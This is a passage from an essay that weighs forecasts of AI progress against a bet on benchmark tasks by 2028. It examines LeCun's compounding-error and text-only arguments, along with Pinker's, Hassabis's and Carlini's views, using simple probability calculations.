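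In March 2025, he also cited as a warning sign that OpenAI's GPT-4.5 was only slightly better than GPT-4 despite costing far more. The jumps on FrontierMath and ARC-AGI-2 came over the following year and a half, so one disappointing model was a poor sign of a plateau. People who bet on slow progress have made similar errors. In Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the bettors admits that extrapolating past trends would have shown he was likely to lose.

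A possible stall belongs in the calculation as a probability. If there is a 20% chance that progress on a task stops completely before the deadline, and otherwise the 18-month half-life applies over 15 months, the forecast of failure holds with probability

0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.56 ≈ 0.65

That is a moderate change from 0.56. To justify a much larger one, a critic would need evidence that a stall had already begun. It would be strong evidence if several flagship models in a row failed to beat their predecessors on newly written tests while developers spent more on each, or if there were a lasting cut in funding or computing power. A company's decision to delay a model for safety reasons shows little about what the method can do, and the judges are supposed to consider feasibility under the bet's terms.

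### LeCun's argument

Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on neural networks and used to be Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models can't lead to human-level intelligence. His argument is about how they work, and he would not give it up just because they had beaten a few benchmarks.

One part of it concerns errors. A language model writes one piece of text at a time, and each piece depends on those before it. Suppose each word has a probability e of taking the answer off course, and the model can't get back. The chance that an answer of n words stays correct is

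(1 − e)ⁿ

If e is one in a thousand, an answer of 1,000 words has a 37% chance of staying correct, and one of 10,000 words has almost none.

The arithmetic is right, but the assumption is too strong. Reasoning models often write thousands of words of working, which usually improves their answers because they can correct earlier mistakes. If a model corrects 99% of its errors, the effective error rate in this example falls to one in 100,000, and the 10,000-word answer has a 90% chance of being correct. Tools that run code or check proofs lower the rate further. LeCun's formula is still a fair warning about long tasks where nobody notices errors.

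His other argument is that text contains too little information about the physical world. A young child has seen far more data than a model has read, and learns from it that unsupported objects fall. In a 2022 interview, LeCun said that even a "GPT-5000" trained only on text would never learn that an object on a table moves with the table when somebody pushes it. Within about a year, models could answer that question correctly. This refuted his example, but answering a question about a table is much easier than controlling a robot that has to push one.

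Marcus and Brundage left physical tasks out of their bet, so this part of LeCun's case has little bearing on it. The bet also allows any kind of AI system. If a company combined a language model with the sort of learned world model LeCun recommends, and the combined system completed eight tasks, Marcus would lose, but LeCun could still be right about language models.

Steven Pinker makes a related argument that intelligence is always good at some problems and not others, and that knowledge of the world has to come from observation and experiment. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander replies that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, that later models will be more intelligent still, and that Pinker has doubted further progress at each stage since GPT-2. His reply is good evidence against a permanent barrier, but it doesn't show when progress will come. Pinker's point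 about experiments matters most for Nobel-calibre discoveries, since a laboratory result can take years even if a model produces the hypothesis quickly.

Even people who expect rapid progress accept some of these criticisms. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, now expects human-level AI in 2028 or 2029, but Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) reports that he has named continual learning, memory and consistent reasoning as unsolved problems. Hassabis sees these as work still to be finished, whereas LeCun cites similar gaps as reasons to start again with another method.

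A structural argument can outweigh a base rate, but it has to be very strong. Raising a forecast of failure from 0.56 to 0.95 takes a likelihood ratio of about 15, meaning that such arguments would have to appear about fifteen times as often for tasks that stay undone as for tasks that get done. The examples of Newcomb, Davis on the Winograd sentences and LeCun's table suggest a much lower ratio, but these are famous failed forecasts, so they make such arguments look worse than they are.

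Carlini points out that physics explains why no tower or balloon can reach the Moon, and that no such law is known for language models. A proof like Turing's would settle the matter if it covered the actual task and the tools that developers are allowed to add. Without such a proof, Carlini asks sceptics to say in advance what a model would have to do to change their minds. He had set such a test himself around 2021, when he expected that models trained to predict the next word would never stay coherent for more than a few paragraphs. When models did so, he said he had been wrong.

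LeCun's argument would deserve much more weight if he used it to name several digital tasks that current trends suggest language models will be able to do by 2028, predicted that they will still fail, and turned out to be right. Carlini would ask something similar of the optimists, since the claim that a machine will do everything a person can do also needs evidence.
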